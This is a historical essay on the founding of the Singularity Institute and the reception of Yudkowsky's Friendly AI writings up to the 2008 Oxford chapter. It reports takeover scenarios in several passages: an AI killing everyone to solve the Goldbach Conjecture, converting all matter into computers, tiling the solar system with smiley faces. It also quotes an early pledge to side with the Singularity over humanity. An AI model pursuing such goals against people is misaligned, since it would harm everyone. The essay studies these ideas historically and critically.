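*Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, dates the founding to 22 July 2000, while Timelines dates it to 27 July. The founders may have signed the papers on one date and the state registered them on the other, but neither source says so. The article names Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, as the founders. Timelines adds Sabine Atkins, whose surname was then Stoeckel.

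Yudkowsky met the entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropians list, an open list where both had taken part for several years and which Yudkowsky had complained about. They met there rather than on the Singularitarian list, which Yudkowsky had set up to bring poor enthusiasts together with internet tycoons.

According to the Wikipedia article, which links to the articles of incorporation and the bylaws, the institute was founded in Atlanta. Neither account explains the choice of city. The most likely reason is that the Atkinses lived there, since Yudkowsky was the one who moved, but that is a guess. It is also unclear who paid. The institute didn't accept donations until April 2001, so the money for its first eight months probably came from the founders, and Brian Atkins is the one most likely to have had some. The sums could have been small, since Yudkowsky's best guess in the Plan for the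 legal costs of setting up a nonprofit was $10,000.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the institute's tax filings back to 2000. Timelines quotes the main purpose given on the early filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute kept this wording until 2007. Organisations normally complete a return after the year it covers, so the first filing may show how the founders described their aim in 2001, not in July 2000. Public copies of these returns usually omit donors' names, so they are unlikely to show who funded the institute.

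Yudkowsky was blunter on the Extropians list. In September 2000, Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to produce research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". He answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He said nothing in that message about making it friendly. The day before, when someone joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians", he had protested that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian.

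He had already marked large parts of the Plan obsolete on 1 September, because his work on a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" had convinced him that a seed AI might need far fewer resources. He now wanted a private research team to design it. The institute had no plans for open-source development and might not need an AI industry at all. This greatly changed who would see the work, since the original plan had invited programmers everywhere to read and improve the code. Yudkowsky kept the old strategy as a fallback, but the nonprofit was the main part of it that he carried out.

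### Readers in Palo Alto

The institute was linked to Silicon Valley through Foresight, a Palo Alto organization concerned mainly with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had used Foresight's 1997 budget of $404,000 as a rough guide to what his own institute might cost. He was also a Foresight Senior Associate, a title for supporters, not employees.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" to the Extropians list on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", though only some sections were complete. He said he would take it to Foresight if he could print it. Timelines quotes a description of this version as "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering". A meeting in California therefore set the deadline, and he hoped people there would read the text. But list members received it first, and Foresight didn't publish it.

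The following spring, Yudkowsky used both channels to ask for money. On 8 April 2001, he told the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that donations were now tax-deductible. Foresight carried a longer notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, probably a little later, since it adds credit cards to the ways of paying. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, and that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". He also reminded readers to attend a Singularity discussion group at that weekend's Foresight Gathering in Palo Alto, where the founders of the institute, still based in Georgia, could meet potential donors.

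## Who read "Creating Friendly AI", and why did its author set it aside?

"Creating Friendly AI" began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky took time off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small paper on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians list on 18 April that the paper was now more than twice as long as the rest of "Coding a Transhuman AI". The paper argues that an AI should want to be friendly of its own accord and should be able to correct its programmers' mistakes about what friendliness is.

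The version history at the end of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) shows how fast the text grew. The draft was 437 kilobytes on 21 March and 744 on 9 April. On 18 April Yudkowsky linked it to the Singularity Institute's website, and changed the year in the copyright notice from 2000 to 2001 and the name from his own to the institute's. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, at 909 kilobytes, together with a set of guidelines for other AI developers.

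Both the April announcement and the preface are addressed to "the academic and futurist communities", but according to the version history, the April version began circulating in the "transhumanist community". Yudkowsky told the list that the institute was showing it to "the community first". The Foresight Institute also ran a notice, *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, in which Yudkowsky hoped to discuss the paper with readers at that weekend's Gathering. So most of the people who heard about it first had been reading him for years.

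Their comments seem to have changed little. The first revision, six days later, includes "some minor suggested bugfixes". By the launch on 15 June the text had grown by about a fifth, but the version history doesn't credit readers with any of the additions.

### "Worthless speculation"

The release also got national press coverage within a day. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, published by Wired News on 19 April, McCullagh (2001) described the text as the work of a 21-year-old who lived in Atlanta, but didn't say where the institute was. Yudkowsky told him that he hoped to show the essay to AI researchers, and perhaps cognitive scientists, and get useful comments from them.

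McCullagh reported that academics didn't seem interested. One well-known researcher, whom he didn't name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was more polite. He said that building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

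Two replies are weak evidence of what academics thought. The article is timestamped 2 a.m. Pacific, about fifteen hours after the announcement reached the Extropians list, so unless someone had sent the two men an advance copy, they were reacting to the idea or to a quick look at a book-length text.

Halevy could have made his objection without reading "Creating Friendly AI". He assumed that people could solve the problem of intelligence first and deal with friendliness afterwards. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might pass the human level so quickly that people would have no time left to work on friendliness. He also told McCullagh that if AI was 50 years away, people had 50 years to plan.

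His answer to the demand for code was less convincing. He admitted that the institute had none, but said it had something "pretty near the code level" that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement, though no project had tried.

The article also quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky had written that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with "Them". This view fits badly with a text about protecting people from AI. McCullagh did not date the essay, so Wired readers could not tell whether Yudkowsky still held both views.

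Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh that afternoon. *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) made part of the exchange public. Yudkowsky did not object to the hostile quotation, but thought there was too much about him and too little about the work. He suggested that McCullagh could have mentioned "probabilistic supergoals", meaning ultimate goals that the AI treats as possibly mistaken. He expected plenty of hostile reactions, and said that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proved nor disproved a theory that was bound to be controversial.

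### Readers who knew him

The Extropians weren't much kinder. Yudkowsky complained to them that the transhumanists finally knew he was for real, and now he had to face the same incredulity from the outside world. Eugene Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not, and sided with the anonymous researcher. Adrian Tymes agreed. Months earlier, he had offered to help program part of the system, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that never came. Tymes wanted him to publish the notes, even if incomplete, so that he and others could see what was missing.

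This criticism was better than the one in Wired because it came from a volunteer who had offered to help build the system. Yudkowsky replied that he was the institute's only full-time employee and that "Friendly AI" had taken all his time. Work on Flare, his planned programming language, couldn't start until somebody was free to run it. The argument was still going five days later, when Matthew Gingell told him to unsubscribe and "do some work". Yudkowsky said he was happy to answer questions about "Friendly AI", since he had now written that vision up.

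"Creating Friendly AI" prints two endorsements before its preface, both from people Yudkowsky already knew. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief technology officer of Webmind, called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler, the chairman of Foresight, wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

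In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel had read a version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" and that the two were trading comments about Friendly AI on SL4. They disagreed about how quickly an AI would grow more intelligent. Goertzel imagined that it would do so slowly and work within a human economy. After Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel asked him how to make the company's own system friendly, and Yudkowsky wrote a paper with diagrams in about a week. Webmind then closed, and the institute lost the only test case it had been cultivating. According to *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Goertzel later rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

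Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, also heard Yudkowsky speak about Friendly AI, at a Foresight meeting in 2000. According to Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Minsky worried that an AI told to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky hadn't got very far, and gave up on him because he didn't seem to want to discuss it. The book includes a very similar case, in which an AI turns all the matter in the universe into computing material to solve a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky classed it as a failure that a good design would avoid.

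A shorter introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, appeared on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website in May 2001 and reached people who would never read the full text. It compares forcing an AI to be friendly to charging at a supposedly locked door and finding it ajar. The introduction argues that an AI wouldn't resist, because it wouldn't have the human motives for rebellion unless somebody put them there.

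### The critic from Wisconsin

The most detailed criticism came two years later from Bill Hibbard, who had written his own book on safe AI. He published *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) on a University of Wisconsin website and posted it to SL4 and another AI mailing list. An academic had now read "Creating Friendly AI" closely, although he did not respond in a journal.

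Hibbard's main objection was political. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them their owners' values, profit and power. He thought only a public movement for regulation could stop this, and Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation as unworkable. Hibbard also pointed out that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The book's definition of friendliness required an AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, which it could do only once it was superintelligent, so until then the programmers would choose its values.

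Yudkowsky answered the next day. He conceded the point about definitions: "Yes, I know. CFAI [Creating Friendly AI] is confessedly incomplete." He said a finished theory would have to describe morality entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information available to the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI, and said that a young AI shouldn't act in the real world at all.

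Yudkowsky didn't concede on politics. He thought that anyone who tried to build a superintelligence to maximise profits would fail to control it, so people fighting over its values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". This follows if getting any chosen value into an AI is extremely hard and the first superintelligence quickly surpasses everybody else. Hibbard's case is much stronger if AIs improve gradually and mostly do what their owners intend. Yudkowsky himself said that he and Hibbard were working from different models of AI.

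### From a proof to a fallback

By May 2003, Yudkowsky was describing the book as incomplete. He had also changed his mind about something more basic, and he explained how in a series of blog posts in 2008. He was writing from memory, and warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year.

In 1996 he had believed that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. A year later he tried to prove that building one was the right choice even if he might be wrong about this. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on Read the Sequences, reconstructs the argument. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has one, building a superintelligence is worth *B* and not building one is worth *N*. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The advantage of building is

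[*pB* + (1 − *p*) × 0] − [*pN* + (1 − *p*) × 0] = *p*(*B* − *N*).

The possibility that life is meaningless doesn't affect the choice, so one should act as if life has a meaning. Yudkowsky thought *B* was greater than *N* because only a superintelligence was likely to find out what that meaning was. By this reasoning, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity was saying either that extermination was right or that nothing was right, in which case there could be no moral objection to building it.

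The algebra works, but the zeros don't represent what people care about. Yudkowsky later saw that he had treated value as a substance that outcomes contain. He had also assumed that when people call something "right", they mean that some argument for it would persuade every possible mind. Even if no such argument exists, people still want to live, and a superintelligence may have no reason to let them.

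He came across this problem in 2000 through the question of whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on Read the Sequences, he recalled that he could have dismissed the question, since by his own argument nothing would be right or wrong in that case. But such people would have a reason to oppose his project, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. The same post calls Atkins its startup funder, so he paid for its first months. Yudkowsky didn't want to take Atkins's money for a project that might ignore Atkins's wish to stay alive.

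So he began to work out how to give an AI a morality to fall back on if it found none by pure logic. At first, Friendly AI was a precaution against a case he thought unlikely. A LessWrong summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes Friendly AI as a contingency plan that gave him a line of retreat. He could now doubt his old view a little at a time without giving up the Singularity.

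### Insurance in 2001, alarm by 2003

According to the later accounts, Yudkowsky recommended Friendly AI in 2001 as something to do "just to be sure", and didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. *Creating Friendly AI* sounds more worried. It says that the future of humanity is at stake, and its glossary describes an unfriendly superintelligence as one that exterminates people and takes them apart for atoms. The two are compatible if he could describe the disaster without quite believing in it, as Yudkowsky (2008) said he had in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because an accident doesn't seem real.

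In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a chapter about general intelligence for an edited volume. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that the AI it described looked a lot like Yudkowsky's account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for people to build. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on Read the Sequences, he wrote that he gave up his attachment to a humanlike design because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. Comparing it with natural selection and human intelligence, which also produce improbable results, let him see what all three had in common.

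Yudkowsky called the AI an optimization process, meaning something that steers the future into a small part of what is possible. He thereby avoided the word "goal", which suggests an agent that might wonder whether its goals are wise, or notice that its programmers meant something else. An optimizer has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a function that ranks the outcomes. It will steer towards whatever outcomes rank highly under the function its programmers gave it. It has no reason to prefer better outcomes unless the function already ranks them higher.

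Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 AI design, in which a mind would search for its own ultimate goal. He concluded that it would have killed everyone and converted all it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably this is because such tools help with almost any goal, and the machine would never have settled on one.

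He dated this realisation to late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, on the LessWrong Wiki, puts the final change in 2003. Either date could be right, since his reply to Hibbard shows that by May 2003 he was most afraid of builders destroying the world by accident. But he hadn't rejected the whole book, because in the same email he referred Hibbard to one of its sections for an account of how reinforcement works. A December 2004 message, in which he mentions his past mistake about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences), confirms that he changed his mind well before the 2008 posts.

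One LessWrong user says that Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" at the time of this epiphany. That can't be right if the epiphany came in late 2002, because Yudkowsky had given a talk on Friendly AI two years earlier.

As a result, he stopped saying he was ready to write code. In 2001 he had told the institute's critics that it lacked only money, but he now thought the real obstacle was lack of knowledge. He found this hard to admit, since AI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they could start as soon as somebody paid them. He wrote that there was no accepted way to say that you intended to build an AI but didn't yet know how. Goertzel commented under the post that there was one, called theoretical AI research, and that plenty of academics did it.

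The people who had asked for running code in 2001 would probably not have been satisfied. Yudkowsky had come to agree with Tymes that something was missing, but he thought the missing piece was a theory, and that programming without it could be fatal.

### Asking what people would want

In June 2004, Yudkowsky told Foresight's readers that his new essay, "Collective Volition", was on the SL4 Wiki (*Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky, 2004). The essay, now called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), replaces only the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI is supposed to do.

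The basic idea is that what people ask for can differ from what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help him by handing over box A. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and proposed that an AI should work this out for humanity. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

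The AI starts with a model of each person's mind and predicts how that person's wishes would develop. It keeps track of three ways in which the prediction can go wrong:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

The AI then looks for wishes on which many people's volitions agree, though a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

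It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

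Like the essay, the definition of friendliness in "Creating Friendly AI" asked the AI to study human minds and work out the answer. But the essay made the answer depend on what people would choose, and it said much more about what to do when they disagreed. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the theory was better than the guidelines because it no longer depended on undefined words like "valid" and "good". He still objected that it took too little account of politics before the Singularity.

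Yudkowsky thought that designing a framework that doesn't automatically kill everyone was harder than choosing the AI's goal. An AI that researchers trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The essay doesn't solve this problem. He compared arguing over the goal to planning the victory party before winning the revolution. By 2004 he had a new account of what an AI should aim at, but he still had to work out how to make an AI aim at it.

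### Obsolete, but available from "San Francisco"

In June 2006, when he circulated his draft chapter for the Oxford volume, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect any links to "Creating Friendly AI" to the chapter. He also says on his website that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes "Creating Friendly AI", and he lists "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" under older essays. Another version of the notice, which a LessWrong user called Tiiba quoted, also covers "Creating Friendly AI" but has a different cut-off. In that version, readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and 2002–2003 is "an iffy call".

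The problem that "Creating Friendly AI" named lasted better than the design it proposed. When Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether the institute's research was useful, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place, though he added that he didn't know its research well.

MIRI has since reissued the book as a typeset PDF. The citation on its title page gives the publisher as "The Singularity Institute, San Francisco, CA" and the date as 15 June 2001, but the institute was in the Atlanta area until 2005. The reissue of "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" has the same imprint with the date 2004, which is also before the move. Whoever prepared these copies may have used a later address.

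The PDF of "Creating Friendly AI" contains other signs of when it was made. It uses the name MIRI, which the institute adopted in 2013. Its reference list includes a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom and a web page accessed on 24 November 2012. The preface gives an email address at intelligence.org, a domain that Yudkowsky's emails from 2001 to 2006 don't use.

The wrong city spreads easily because scholars can copy the citation on the title page. The reissue's own reference list already gives San Francisco for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", another of the institute's texts from 2001. A bibliography entry that gives San Francisco therefore shows which copy the scholar used, but it is not reliable evidence of where Yudkowsky wrote the text or where the institute was. The Wired article is much better evidence, since McCullagh interviewed Yudkowsky that week and had no reason to get Atlanta wrong.

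Some of the supporting documents have changed in the same way. One SL4 archive has a June 2004 message in which Yudkowsky appears to sign off with a link to intelligence.org. The archive generated that page in July 2013, and copies elsewhere of his emails from 2003 and 2006 have the old address, singinst.org. The book version of his memoir has him thinking in 2000 that Atkins was "paying for MIRI right now".

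## How did a chapter written in California come to be published by Oxford?

Yudkowsky began his Oxford chapter soon after moving to California with the institute in February 2005. Eleven months before the move, the institute had hired its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, who had helped organise a futurist conference at Stanford. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, according to *Yudkowsky*, the blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article. Dozens of the institute's donors and supporters already lived in the area.

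The institute explained the move in a notice on its news page, which Ruby's *The SF Bay Area* quotes from an archived copy. It said that being in Silicon Valley should help its staff stay in touch with donors and "cultivate team members and additional collaborators". The notice also confirms the month, placing Yudkowsky in the Bay Area "since February". But the institute must have written it at least six months later, because it mentions that the advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, lived there too, and he only arrived in August. Timelines cites the same news page for the exact day, 2 February.

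The institute had far less than the roughly $100 million Yudkowsky had once wanted before opening offices there. Its fundraising drive from July to October 2004 had brought in $35,000.

### Thiel's first money

Peter Thiel's matching offer can't have paid for the move, because it opened ten and a half months later, on 20 December 2005. By the time it closed on 19 February 2006, the offer and the donations it matched had brought in $200,000, nearly six times what the 2004 drive had raised. Thiel joined the institute's advisory board on 13 February. Forbes (2009) put his donations at "more than $100,000".

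Timelines credits Emerson's leadership with both the move and Thiel's support, but doesn't say how the institute and Thiel came into contact. The order of events fits the reason the institute had given for moving.

In May 2006 Stanford hosted the first Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute founded with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Yudkowsky as a speaker alongside Nick Bostrom, one of the chapter's editors, and Thiel, Yudkowsky's biggest new donor. The draft went out three weeks after the conference. Nothing connects Thiel to the book itself.

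### An editor who already knew him

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other from the Extropians list, which Bostrom had joined in the 1990s. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), they often corresponded. On 14 October 2004 the institute announced an advisory board whose first two members were Bostrom and Christine Peterson of Foresight. So Bostrom was formally advising Yudkowsky's employer before Yudkowsky started the chapter.

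By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford. Two years later the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough, the institute's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, but they also wrote about the gravest dangers to humanity, which were not yet an established academic subject.

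Bostrom had very few authors to choose from in 2005 for a chapter on the dangers of AI, and he already knew Yudkowsky, who worked on little else. That is probably how Yudkowsky came to write the chapter, but no letter of invitation or later account by either man confirms it. It's also unclear who suggested his second chapter for the book, on the psychology of human error.

### "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence"

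Yudkowsky had written for an academic volume once before. On 7 April 2002 he announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on SL4. It was meant for a collection on general AI edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel had endorsed "Creating Friendly AI".

"Levels" develops the theory presented in "General Intelligence and Seed AI", one of the institute's 2001 texts. It describes a mind as having five layers of organisation, each dependent on those beneath it: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky then discusses the advantages an AI would have over an evolved mind, especially if it could improve its own design. In November 2005 the Wikipedia article still described "Levels" as the most detailed public version of the institute's AI theory.

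The collection was still forthcoming at that date, under the title "Real AI". Springer published it in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, five years after the draft. By then Yudkowsky had abandoned the humanlike design that Emil Gilliam had noticed in the text.

When Yudkowsky began writing for Bostrom, he had one chapter awaiting publication by an academic publisher but had apparently not yet published anything with one. He got both commissions from editors he knew through the same small circle of mailing lists.

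### The draft goes to eight lists

Yudkowsky began the Oxford chapters in 2005 and was still checking the literature for the AI chapter early the next year. He writes there that he had found no major works on the subject to cite "as of January 2006".

Yudkowsky released both drafts on 4 June 2006. The AI chapter was then called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", and he advised anyone who meant to read both to start with the one on human error. The message went to:

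- SL4
- the Extropy chat list, which had replaced the old Extropians list
- the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list
- a list on artificial general intelligence
- a Bay Area futurist group
- two further Yahoo groups, called "transhumantech" and "sing"
- the institute's volunteers.

Only the list on general intelligence was mainly for people trying to build AI. Most of the others were for transhumanists and futurists, much the same audience his essay had in 1996.

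Bill Hibbard, the critic from Wisconsin, complained within two days that the chapter had misrepresented him. Yudkowsky's reply on 6 June is the best evidence of how the book's editors influenced the text. They had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was arguing against. He found this difficult because most of them had expressed those views only in conversation or on email lists, and he thought it unfair to judge an email written in thirty minutes as if it were a published paper. But Hibbard had published his views, and Yudkowsky read the online version of his book, then searched his articles for a passage with the same ideas because he "specifically wanted a journal citation".

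He told Hibbard that the passage came from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but it came from *ACM SIGGRAPH Computer Graphics*, which isn't an AI journal. He was used to arguing with whoever turned up on a mailing list. Because of the request, he now needed an opponent whose work he could properly cite, and Hibbard was one of the few people who could supply a reference.

Because of the length limit, Yudkowsky also left out AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which he would have liked to use as a cleaner example of the same mistake. It would have taken far too long to introduce, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it, "let alone a general academic audience". His message two days earlier had only called the chapter introductory, but this remark shows that he was writing for newcomers with university training.

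Robin Hanson, by now an economist at George Mason University, also objected. He replied to Yudkowsky on 10 June that the chapter on human error was excellent, but he thought the AI chapter relied on unstated intuitions. Yudkowsky also posted the human error chapter's section on the conjunction fallacy to SL4. The fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. Richard Loosemore, a critic on the list, was still disputing the section in late August (Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*).

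### The August version

MIRI's website has a Korean translation of the next known version of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). That version is dated 31 August and gives Yudkowsky's address as the Singularity Institute, Palo Alto, California. Palo Alto is about fifteen miles from Santa Clara, where he had settled the year before. He may have moved, or he may simply have given the institute's address, but either way he was in Silicon Valley.

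Yudkowsky explained the new title in the text. He thought underestimating the good that AI could do was as dangerous as underestimating the harm, since a powerful AI might help people deal with the other risks in the book. So he didn't want a title that mentioned only the risks of AI.

In the August version, Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments. They include Bostrom and his co-editor, Milan Ćirković; Hanson, Hibbard, Goertzel and Gilliam; Michael Wilson, a researcher at the institute; and Michael Roy Ames, who had set up its Canadian branch. Two of the people thanked had been publicly critical. Yudkowsky also added the footnote he had promised Hibbard, with a link to Hibbard's reply, so the open release had changed the text in at least one place.

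The book was still some way from the printer. The chapter's reference to its companion on human error has "XXX-YYY" in place of a chapter or page number. Nearly two years passed before publication, and it is uncertain how much Yudkowsky or the editors changed in that time. Yudkowsky has a copy of the chapter on his website that he still labels a draft (Yudkowsky 2008). Its copyright line has his name and the year 2007, and its licence lets anyone copy and distribute the text as long as they credit him and don't alter it, so people could read the chapter without buying the Oxford volume.

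### Who else was in the book

*Global Catastrophic Risks* came out on 3 July 2008 as a £25 hardback, with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, fills pages 308–345, according to its bibliographic record.

Yudkowsky had no post at Oxford, but both editors had ties to the university. The bookseller TextbookRush lists their posts at the time of the 2011 paperback. Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Ćirković was a research professor at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and a research associate of Bostrom's institute. Oxford University Press is itself a department of the university, according to the copyright page of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

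Baum (2009), of Pennsylvania State University's geography department, reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis* and counted 25 authors and 22 chapters. Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. The other contributors included the physicist Fred Adams, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner, and Yacov Haimes, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Peter Taylor, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the insurance market Lloyd's, wrote about insurance.

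The editors defined a global catastrophe as an event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Thirteen of the chapters each cover one risk. The editors put AI under "risks from unintended consequences", together with climate change, pandemics, physics experiments and social collapse. They put nuclear war and nanotechnology in a separate group for hostile acts, although they admitted the boundaries were fuzzy. AI's placement suited Yudkowsky, who by then was most afraid of an accident.

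The website for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* recommends the book to anyone interested in the big issues of the time, to students of science, technology and public policy, and to academics, policy-makers and professionals. Baum described the audience more narrowly, as academics and professionals from many disciplines. The eight mailing lists would mostly not have reached either audience.

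### Was the chapter peer-reviewed?

The same website quotes *Nature* as calling the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information". This could mean several things.

A journal editor normally sends an article to specialists whom the author hasn't chosen, and can reject it on their advice. For an edited volume, the editors usually pick the authors, often by invitation, and comment on the drafts. The publisher then decides whether to take the book as a whole. Oxford University Press normally asks outside readers to assess a proposal, and a board of Oxford academics, the Delegates, has to approve it. The outside readers may see only an outline and some sample chapters, and they judge whether the book is worth publishing more than whether each argument is sound.

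There is good evidence that the editors commented on Yudkowsky's draft and made at least one substantial request. The press has published no readers' reports, and nothing shows whether anyone who worked in AI assessed the chapter on its behalf. *Nature*'s phrase is praise for the whole book and doesn't show who reviewed what. Goertzel and Hibbard knew the field, but they commented on a public draft and had no power to block the chapter.

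Suitable referees would have been hard to find anyway. Yudkowsky wrote that the technical literature hardly discussed the subject, so he had to analyse it from his own point of view and defend his own conclusions in the space he had. A referee from mainstream AI could have checked what he said about neural networks, but very few people besides Bostrom had studied whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom was also on the advisory board of Yudkowsky's employer, and a journal would normally expect an editor in that position to declare the connection or let someone else handle the paper. He was not an uncritical friend, though, and had challenged Yudkowsky very directly in 1998.

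Baum found the finished book uneven. Several chapters had missing references, and some were "clearly more authoritative than others", though he didn't say which. He was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" risks without strong institutional research support. He was praising the choice of subject, which is little evidence of whether Yudkowsky's argument was right.

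"Peer-reviewed" is therefore too strong a description of the chapter on this evidence. It is safer to describe it as "editor-reviewed, in a book that a university press accepted."

### What the Oxford name changed

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited the chapter in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook in university courses around the world. It was published on 11 December 2009, seventeen months after the Oxford volume. According to Timelines, this was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky. In 2001, an AI researcher had dismissed "Creating Friendly AI", which had the same central idea, as worthless speculation.

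Oxford University Press's imprint probably helped, because a textbook author can cite a chapter it published without having to explain who wrote it. But the timing doesn't prove that the imprint was the reason for the citation. Russell taught at Berkeley and Norvig worked for Google in Mountain View, so both were near the institute's new home. Norvig had also spoken at the institute's Singularity Summit in September 2007, before the Oxford book was out. He could have learned about Friendly AI there and then looked for something respectable to cite.

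Later scholars have also referred to the chapter. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* names it first in a list of publications on AI safety, before a 2012 work by Goertzel and a 2014 one by Bostrom. The list is in date order and covers only "recent years", so coming first isn't a sign of special importance. The list leaves out everything Yudkowsky had put on the web before the chapter.

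It's harder to say how often people have cited the chapter. Timelines has a table of yearly Google Scholar results for the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which rise from none in 2008 to 138 in 2020, but no comparable figures exist for the chapter. The table also shows two mentions for 2001 and one for 2004, before the institute had that name, probably because MIRI later reissued old texts. Even a good citation count would not separate the effect of the Oxford name from that of the free copy, since someone who read the chapter on Yudkowsky's website would still normally cite the book.

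Ough places Yudkowsky's arrival in academia slightly later, when he co-wrote research with Bostrom after *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By then Springer and Oxford had published three of Yudkowsky's chapters, but he had written all of them as an employee of the Singularity Institute.

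## What does the Oxford chapter argue, and how do the objections stand?

In the Oxford chapter, Yudkowsky explains how well-meaning people could destroy humanity by building an AI they misunderstand. He had described such a disaster in 2001 without quite believing in it. By 2006 he expected it unless somebody did years of difficult work first.

### From overconfidence to catastrophe

Yudkowsky (2006) begins by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He contrasts AI researchers with astronomers, who know they can't build a star and have never promised one. AI researchers did make huge promises, which he blames on how easily people come to believe they understand intelligence. He argues that not knowing how to make an AI friendly is deadly only when builders wrongly believe they know how.

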